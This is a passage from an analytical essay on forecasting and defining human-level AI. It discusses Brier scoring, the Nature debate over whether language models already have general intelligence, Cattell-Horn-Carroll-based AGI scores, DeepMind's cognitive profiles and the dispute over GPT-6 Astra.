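Experts and superforecasters both underestimated progress on benchmarks, but having underestimated it least is only limited evidence of good judgment about human-level AI. Someone who expected *r* to be half what it was should now expect human-level AI sooner. However, most of the questions favored people who expected fast progress. Someone who expected it in everything would have done very well on MATH, MMLU and the Olympiad without understanding any of them, and badly on altered pictures. The same improvements in language models also produced all of the successes, so predicting them correctly counts for less than several independent predictions would. The institute found no clear link between people's accuracy on the short-term questions and their estimates of long-term risk, so choosing the most accurate forecasters would not have settled the dispute.

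The Brier score is also a poor guide to an event that happens once, because it can favour the worse forecaster until the event happens. Suppose that each January a sceptic puts the chance of AGI that year at 1% and a cautious forecaster puts it at 10%, and that AGI arrives in the tenth year. In each of the first nine years, the sceptic scores 0.0001 and the cautious forecaster scores 0.01, which is 100 times worse. In the tenth year, the sceptic scores 0.98 and the cautious forecaster 0.81, so the sceptic's average over the decade is worse, at 0.098 compared with 0.090.

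In their review for RAND, Sarma and colleagues identify the lack of settled AGI forecasts as a basic weakness of the field. Language models drafted most of the review, and human researchers directed, checked and revised the work. The researchers find it somewhat reassuring that surveys, prediction markets and models of computing trends have all moved towards earlier dates, because agreement between independent methods strengthens the evidence. But the methods are less independent than they look, since survey respondents and market bettors read about the same new models. Sarma and colleagues also note that people with similar training, in the same organisation and with the same data, often reach very different conclusions, even when they agree on a definition.

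Scores on MATH can be checked against an agreed answer key, but someone has to judge whether human-level AI has arrived. The 2022 tournament asked when the philosopher Nick Bostrom would affirm that AGI existed. Superforecasters gave that a 1% chance by 2030 and a 21% chance by 2050. The 2026 panel leaves the decision to a majority vote of its panelists.

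## Whether human-level intelligence has already arrived

Some scholars think machines have already reached human-level intelligence. *Does AI already have human-level intelligence?*, a comment published in *Nature* in February 2026, says that large language models do. It was written by four scholars at the University of California San Diego: the philosopher Eddy Keming Chen, the computer scientist Mikhail Belkin, the linguist Leon Bergen and David Danks, who works on data science and philosophy. If they are right, *N* − *m* is already zero, and anyone who forecasts human-level AI for 2030 or 2050 must be forecasting something else.

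### The argument in *Nature*

Chen and his colleagues informally defined a generally intelligent system as one that can do almost all the cognitive tasks a human can. According to *Is Artificial General Intelligence Here?*, an article on the philosophy news site Daily Nous, they admitted that any exact threshold would be arbitrary. But they thought they could rely on clear cases, such as people, who have general intelligence, and pocket calculators, which do not.

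Erika Johnson, writing for their university, explains that they looked for breadth (ability in several areas, such as mathematics, language and practical reasoning) and depth (strong performance in each). They did not require perfection, mastery of every task, a human way of thinking or superhuman ability, since no individual person has all of these. This is a fair complaint about some definitions. Almost everyone alive would fail Hassabis's test, for example, which asked for the creativity of an Einstein or a Mozart.

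They sorted their evidence into three tiers. The first is basic literacy and adequate conversation. The second includes gold-medal performance at olympiads, doctoral-level problem solving in several fields, and competent practical and creative reasoning. The third is revolutionary scientific discovery, which very few people achieve. They argued that the best models had reached the first two tiers. In a Turing test that other San Diego researchers reported in March 2025, judges exchanged text messages and had to pick out the human. They chose OpenAI's GPT-4.5 73% of the time, more often than they chose the actual people.

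Philosophers call the step from this evidence to intelligence an *inference to the best explanation*. We make the same inference about other people: without looking inside their heads, we conclude that intelligence best explains what they do and say. Chen and colleagues want to judge machines the same way, and they answered the usual objections on that basis. The right-hand column of the table adds a difficulty with each answer, including some raised by readers of Daily Nous.

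| Objection | Answer from Chen and colleagues | Difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Models have no internal model of the world | It takes only the ability to predict what would happen if circumstances were different | Models do this well in some situations and badly in others |
| They have no body | People would call an alien intelligent even if it communicated only by radio | Handling objects is one of the things people do with their minds |
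| They have no goals of their own | The Oracle of Delphi answered only when someone asked | Many jobs require noticing a problem that nobody has pointed out |
| They make things up | People have false memories and biases too | People can often tell which of their answers are shaky |
| They need far more data than a child | Someone who took ten years to master chess plays as well as someone who took one | A slow learner cannot pick up a new job as fast as a new employee |

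The answer about bodies is the most problematic. Chen and colleagues called the objection anthropocentric and noted that Stephen Hawking worked almost entirely through text and synthesised speech. The philosopher Daniel Story replied on Daily Nous that their own definition was anthropocentric, since it measures a system by what humans can do. The radio alien might well be intelligent without being able to do almost all human cognitive tasks. *Turing cycles* (2026), a blog post about the comment, similarly objects that it shifts from "general intelligence" to "artificial general intelligence". There is good evidence that language models have broad, flexible competence, but weaker evidence that they can do "almost all cognitive tasks", which is the claim a forecaster of human-level AI needs.

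### How much behaviour can prove

Another philosopher, Tim Maudlin, objected to the inference itself. A machine that only looked up replies in an enormous table, which listed a sensible reply to every possible message, could converse perfectly without any intelligence. Nobody could build such a table, since a vocabulary of 10,000 words allows 10²⁰⁰ possible 50-word messages and the observable universe has only about 10⁸⁰ atoms. Maudlin grants this, but argues that intelligence cannot consist in producing good output.

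He also argued that it is not bias to judge a person and a machine differently on the same behaviour. A shopper can recognise fruit at a glance, but would look more carefully after learning that factories had been turning out convincing imitations. Some invented numbers show how much this matters. Suppose a candidate answers ten hard questions correctly, and anyone with the relevant ability would manage this 90% of the time. A person without the ability, and without help, might manage it 1% of the time. A machine without the ability, but with practice on very similar questions, might manage it 60% of the time. The support that the result gives to the claim of ability is then

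person: 0.9 / 0.01 = 90
machine: 0.9 / 0.6 = 1.5

An exam result that is strong evidence of a person's intelligence is almost worthless as evidence of a machine's, because the machine may have practised similar questions. Its answers become good evidence again if the questions are unlike any it has practised. Maudlin goes further and says that output alone could never persuade him that a machine is intelligent. His objection is about what intelligence is, and a forecaster can leave that question open and still predict when machines will be able to do what people do.

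### Two replies from the critics

Marcus replied in *Nature* with Walter Quattrociocchi, a computer scientist, and Valerio Capraro, a behavioural scientist. In the longer version, *Rumors of AGI's arrival have been greatly exaggerated*, they accused Chen and colleagues of redefining AGI. They said the term originally meant robust, flexible competence in new situations, and that success on fixed tests does not demonstrate it. Developers can train on a test or on similar material, and Turing test judges can be gullible. The chatbot Eugene Goostman reportedly passed a Turing test with superficial tricks.

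They also borrowed a lesson from psychology. In the 1960s, experimenters trained pigeons to distinguish photographs with people from those without, and the pigeons could then sort new ones. Nobody concluded that pigeons reason abstractly about people, because similar behaviour can come from very different processes. The difference may show up only when the situation changes.

Quattrociocchi and colleagues' best evidence is a study in which people and language models judged the reliability of news sources under the same conditions. The two groups often agreed. But when the evidence was thin or conflicting, people tended to lower their confidence or withhold judgement, while the models answered confidently even when the material included warnings that it was uncertain. The models therefore lacked a specific human ability, and anyone can test the next model for it.

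Their economic evidence is less convincing. They cite an estimate that AI will raise productivity by no more than 0.66% over ten years, and argue that such a small gain is inconsistent with general intelligence. But the estimate is a forecast, and a technology's economic effect also depends on its price, the law and how quickly firms reorganise their work, so a machine could match a well-educated adult for years before the statistics showed it.

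Alfredo Vannacci, a pharmacologist at the University of Florence, argued in a letter to *Nature*, *AI and the human mind* (2026), that Chen and colleagues had treated both people and language models as black boxes when only people are. Nobody fully understands how the brain produces thought, so we have no alternative to intelligence as an explanation for human behaviour. Engineers do know that language models work by statistically predicting the next piece of text, and in his view this explains what the models do without appealing to intelligence.

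However, "statistical prediction" describes only part of how developers train a model, leaving out the later training by reinforcement, and it does not explain what the model can do. The term fits GPT-2, which could not count trophies on a table, and much of the training of models that now solve olympiad problems. Bergen told Johnson that researchers lack a detailed account of how these abilities emerged. Even a complete account would not settle the matter, because a chess program still plays well after someone explains its code. Vannacci says that AGI is possible in principle, but he would require behaviour that a machine's known mechanism cannot fully explain. By that rule, engineers could never recognise intelligence in a machine they fully understood.

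### Scoring machines on a theory of human abilities

Both sides of the exchange in *Nature* relied on an informal idea of human intelligence. Psychologists have a more exact one, and an AI research team had already applied it to machines. *A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) defined AGI as a machine whose thinking is at least as versatile and skilled as a well-educated adult's. Dan Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, a research organisation. His 32 co-authors include Kevin McGrew, a psychologist who helped develop the theory behind the paper's scoring, and Marcus.

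That theory, known as the Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, is based on *factor analysis*, a statistical method that groups tests whose scores tend to rise and fall together. If people who do well at recalling lists also tend to do well at recalling stories, but are not especially quick, then memory and speed are probably separate abilities. The theory draws on more than a century of such studies and puts general intelligence at the top, broad abilities such as visual processing below it, and dozens of narrow abilities at the bottom. Most intelligence tests that psychologists give to individuals follow it to some degree.

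Hendrycks and colleagues chose ten broad abilities, gave each a weight of 10%, and adapted human tests to measure them. The table shows two OpenAI models' scores for each ability, out of ten.

| Ability | Example | GPT-4 (2023) | GPT-5 (2025) |
|---|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | Knowing what happens to a glass bottle dropped on concrete | 8 | 9 |
| Reading and writing | Finding the warranty period in a document | 6 | 10 |
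| Mathematics | Solving problems from arithmetic to calculus | 4 | 10 |
| On-the-spot reasoning | Working out an unstated rule from feedback | 0 | 7 |
| Working memory | Answering questions about a long film just watched | 2 | 4 |
| Long-term memory storage | Recalling what someone said yesterday | 0 | 0 |
| Long-term memory retrieval | Listing uses for a pencil, and not inventing facts | 4 | 4 |
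| Visual processing | Finding the way through a maze | 0 | 4 |
| Auditory processing | Transcribing speech or keeping a beat | 0 | 6 |
| Speed | Reacting quickly to a picture or sound | 3 | 3 |
| **Total** | | **27%** | **57%** |

GPT-5 came out 29 months after GPT-4 and scored 30 points more. If the total kept rising at that pace, machines would gain the remaining 43 points in 43 × 29/30, or about 42 months, and reach 100% in early 2029. But long-term memory storage did not improve at all between the two models, and without improvement it would never reach its full ten points. Two models are too few to establish either trend, but they show how a rising total can hide the slowest ability, which determines when machines reach 100%.

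Hendrycks and colleagues recognised that a high total can hide a serious weakness. A model with full marks for everything except long-term storage would score 90%, yet it would have a kind of amnesia and need someone to explain the job again every day. They therefore recommended publishing all ten scores alongside the total. *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI* (2025) criticises the use of a simple average and proposes an alternative. The geometric mean, which multiplies the ten scores and takes the tenth root, is one way to penalise a weak ability. GPT-5's zero for storage would reduce its whole score to zero, but a single point for storage would raise it to about 49%, so this formula exaggerates the weakness.

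Whether amnesia rules out human-level intelligence depends on what one wants to know. In 1953 a surgeon treating Henry Molaison for epilepsy removed most of his hippocampus on both sides, and afterwards he could form almost no lasting memories of events. He still scored above average on an intelligence test, and nobody would deny that he was intelligent, but he needed care for the rest of his life. A reader of Daily Nous compared language models to patients with memory disorders. Chen and colleagues can therefore discount the zero for memory, but an employer who wants to replace an office manager cannot.

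Developers partly make up for the missing ability by giving a model a very long record of earlier work or letting it search a database. Hendrycks and colleagues called these workarounds "capability contortions" and said they are expensive and fail when a task requires weeks of accumulated experience. They thought a real solution might be a part of the model that keeps adjusting its connections as it works. They considered a score of 100% unlikely within a year.

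### Criticisms of the score

The choice of abilities and weights matters as much as the test results. *A minimal dynamical model of human-AI cognitive coevolution* (2026) notes that McGrew's version of the theory has 16 broad abilities, and that Hendrycks and colleagues left out six physical or sensory ones. These include smell, touch and bodily movement. They did so deliberately, because they wanted to measure the mind rather than its sensors and limbs. *Taming the Centaur(s) with LAPITHS* (2026) draws on the same theory but gives half of the total weight to sensory and motor ability. A disembodied model with perfect scores for language, reasoning, mathematics and vision would get

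0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 0 = 0.5

or 50%. Psychologists' research cannot settle which weighting is right. Factor analysis reveals which abilities people have, but not how much each should count towards matching them.

*Definitional alignment before capability alignment* credits Hendrycks and colleagues with fixing the list of abilities in advance, so that nobody can drop those a model does badly on. But it notes that their definition covers many areas without requiring a machine to transfer what it knows to new conditions, and leaves unclear whether a machine may wait to be prompted. Marcus signed this definition, which a system could satisfy by performing well on a list of tasks, yet a few months later he argued that performance on tasks is not enough. Hendrycks and colleagues do say that passing a particular dataset seldom proves that a machine has mastered the task. This narrows the gap between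 the two positions but does not close it, because their measure still rests entirely on behaviour.

Another problem is that psychologists designed the tests for people. An adult who can do calculus can almost certainly also remember yesterday's conversation, so a psychologist can test a few abilities and infer a lot about the rest. GPT-5 got full marks for mathematics and none for memory storage. A good score therefore predicts less about a machine's other abilities than about a person's, so an examiner has to test many more of them directly.

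### DeepMind's profiles

In March 2026 Google DeepMind proposed a way to measure machine intelligence that does not produce a total score. In *Measuring Progress Toward AGI*, Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues (2026) criticized earlier efforts, including one by Hendrycks and colleagues, for not covering all of human cognition and for lacking solid comparisons with human performance. The team included Legg and Matthew Botvinick, who had both replied to Lake and colleagues in 2017.

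They listed eight basic faculties: perception, generation (producing speech, text or movement), attention, learning, memory, reasoning, metacognition and executive functions such as planning. Metacognition is knowledge of one's own thinking, including awareness of when one is likely to be wrong, which the models in the news study seemed to lack. Two further faculties, problem solving and social cognition, combine the others.

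In their procedure, examiners give the system a wide range of tasks that it cannot have seen, and independent auditors check the tasks. A representative sample of adults with at least a secondary education does the same tasks under the same conditions. The examiners then calculate what percentage of these people the system outperforms on each of the ten faculties, and report the results as a profile.

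Burnell and colleagues write that a system above the human median on all ten faculties can match at least half of the people in the sample. This understates how hard it would be to meet that standard. If the faculties were independent, only (1/2)¹⁰, or about one person in 1,000, would be above the median on all ten. Human abilities tend to be correlated, but even if every pair had a correlation of 0.5, the proportion would be about one in 11 (assuming normally distributed scores). They also write that a system below the median on one or more faculties has significant cognitive weaknesses. By that standard, most people would too. Chen and colleagues' warning about demanding more of machines than of people applies here.

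Burnell and colleagues count a system's built-in tools as part of it, so a model with a good external notebook could score well on memory. Hendrycks and colleagues would probably call that a contortion. The two teams could therefore disagree about whether the same machine had human-level memory.

DeepMind's framework, which takes its definition of human-level intelligence from psychology, can't yet settle such arguments, because the paper profiles three imaginary systems. Good private tests did not yet exist for attention, learning, metacognition or social cognition. *Measuring progress toward AGI* (Burnell and Kelly, 2026), the company's announcement, invited outsiders to build the missing tests in a contest.

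### The dispute over GPT-6 Astra

Six months later, at the launch of Astra on 3 September, OpenAI's president, Brockman, told reporters that he personally believed the company had reached AGI, and ended the briefing with "Welcome to the AGI era", as Fried (2026) reported in *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts*. He had earlier put progress toward AGI at 70 to 80%. He left users to decide whether the model met the definition, and OpenAI's launch materials made no formal claim, according to Business Standard's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra revives AGI debate as autonomy, cyber skills improve*.

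The company's own charter defines AGI as highly autonomous systems that outperform people at most economically valuable work. By this definition, Astra's results were mixed. It completed 59.3% of a set of realistic office tasks and 41.4% of a test of automating multi-step work, though both figures would be more informative with human scores for comparison. Live Science reports that Astra ranked well below its predecessor's former position on an independent test of tasks from 44 occupations. None of this suggests that Astra outperformed people at most paid work.

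In September, three days after the launch, Huang wrote that AGI had arrived but gave no criterion for it. His claim the previous March had used the billion-dollar business test, which the podcaster Lex Fridman had proposed to him (Fortune, 2026). Marcus accused Huang of trying to take over a scientific question "by corporate fiat" and said that Astra met only one or two of his own ten criteria, according to Business Today's *Nvidia's Jensen Huang declares 'AGI has arrived'* (2026).

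Those criteria are the ten tasks from Marcus's bet with Brundage. In *AGI Has Arrived, But It's Just Barely Competent*, Forrester accuses Marcus of moving the goalposts. It notes that he helped write the definition based on a well-educated adult, and that several of the ten tasks look more like tests of superintelligence. The criticism is fair, since few well-educated adults could write a Pulitzer-quality book. Astra's failure on the list therefore does not show that it falls short of the definition he signed. Scores on the ten Cattell-Horn-Carroll abilities, especially long-term storage, would be better evidence.

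In *Hot take on GPT-6 Astra*, Marcus (2026) called the model a genuine advance and felt vindicated that it built symbolic models of the games in ARC-AGI-3. But he wanted to know how robust this ability was, and expected many failures on open-ended tasks whose answers are hard to check. ARC Prize, which had measured Astra's near-perfect score, also declined to call it AGI.

Academic specialists also objected. Toby Walsh, a computer scientist at the University of New South Wales, said in Information Age's *OpenAI says 'the AGI era' is here. Experts disagree* (2026) that he was confident people would find trivial things that an eight-year-old can do and Astra cannot. He may well be right, but a few such failures would not refute a claim about *almost all* cognitive tasks. Rebecca Johnson, who studies AI evaluation at the University of Sydney, criticised the charter, saying its threshold could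 move without any change in the machine because what counts as economically valuable depends on wages, laws and what a society chooses to reward.

Some OpenAI leaders were also cautious. Chief executive Sam Altman had recently called AGI an irrelevant marketing term. Chief scientist Jakub Pachocki called Astra "An Alien Mind" and wrote that AI only simulates facets of human behaviour, according to Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI claims GPT-6 Astra is an ethereal 'Alien Mind' with AGI-like qualities*.

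The people who popularised the term AGI disagree as well. For *AI labs are claiming “AGI” is imminent*, Musser interviewed Ben Goertzel, who used the term as a book title. Goertzel had tried Astra and found that it lacked a creative spark and did only what he could do himself, though faster. Joscha Bach, another early advocate, thinks a truly intelligent system would learn more than people do from far less reading. Blaise Agüera y Arcas, a vice president at Google, dates AGI to the first large language models. He distinguishes generality from level of ability. A calculator is superhuman but narrow, whereas early language models were barely articulate but could attempt an open-ended range of tasks. The distinction is useful, but a system can be general in his sense and still be worse than people at almost everything.

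### One intelligence or several

Agüera y Arcas argues that a machine that masters language gains a much broader capacity, because predicting text requires knowledge of the world. Cognitive scientists know that in humans, reasoning can survive the loss of language. Musser points out that some people with brain damage lose the ability to speak or understand words but can still do mathematics and play chess. Language and reasoning are not clearly separated in a language model, so the human evidence cannot show that a fluent machine lacks reasoning, but it is a reason to test reasoning separately.

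Cognitive scientists also disagree about whether general intelligence exists at all. Chen and colleagues called the view that nobody has it, not even people, coherent and interesting, but set it aside as too remote from most discussion of AI. Gopnik, who compares machines with children, has long held a similar view. She thinks there are many kinds of intelligence and that some of them conflict. For example, a mind has to entertain unlikely ideas to explore well but ignore them to get things done. In her account, children specialise in exploring and adults in getting things done.

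A 2014 experiment by Gopnik and three colleagues supports this. They showed four- and five-year-olds and university students a toy machine that lit up when someone placed certain blocks on it. In one version, it lit up only if two of the right blocks were on it together. After seeing examples of this unusual rule, the children applied it to new blocks more readily than the students did. The students tended to assume that each block worked by itself, as causes usually do. A single scale that ranks the students above the children in general cannot explain this result.

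Gopnik regards large language models as *cultural technologies*, like writing or libraries, which let people use what others have discovered. She thinks it makes little sense to ask whether such a model is as intelligent as a person. The comparison to writing or libraries works well for questions whose answers are in the training text. It works less well for Astra, which explored games it had never seen and worked out their rules, something a library cannot do. Her claim that machines do not explore as children do now needs evidence from harder cases, such as handling unfamiliar objects.

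Other researchers see the models as much closer to human minds. In 2025 a team led by the cognitive scientists Marcel Binz and Eric Schulz further trained a language model on more than ten million choices people had made in 160 psychology experiments. The resulting model, Centaur, predicted new participants' choices better than psychologists' own models in almost every experiment. Binz and Schulz presented it as a step towards a single model of human cognition. *Taming the Centaur(s) with LAPITHS*, as its title suggests, calls for a stricter basis for interpreting such results. The pigeons are a reason to agree, because Centaur may predict people's choices without choosing the way people do.

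The Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory supports the idea of general intelligence, because people who do well on one kind of mental test tend to do well on the others. Ilić and Gignac (2024) found a similar pattern among language models, though Hendrycks and colleagues cite their study for a link with the amount of computing used in training, so bigger models may simply be better at most things. This evidence is compatible with Gopnik's, because the correlations describe differences among people who take the same tests, or among models built in much the same way, while she compares different kinds of mind. For example, a four-year-old who would fail most of an adult's tests can still learn some things better than the adults who pass them.

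If Gopnik is right, "human-level AI" has no single arrival date, because there is no single level of human intelligence to reach. Forecasters would have to specify the ability and the age of the human they are comparing the machine with. For example, they could still ask when a robot will be able to pick up an unfamiliar toy and figure out how it works as quickly as a four-year-old does, which psychologists already know how to test.
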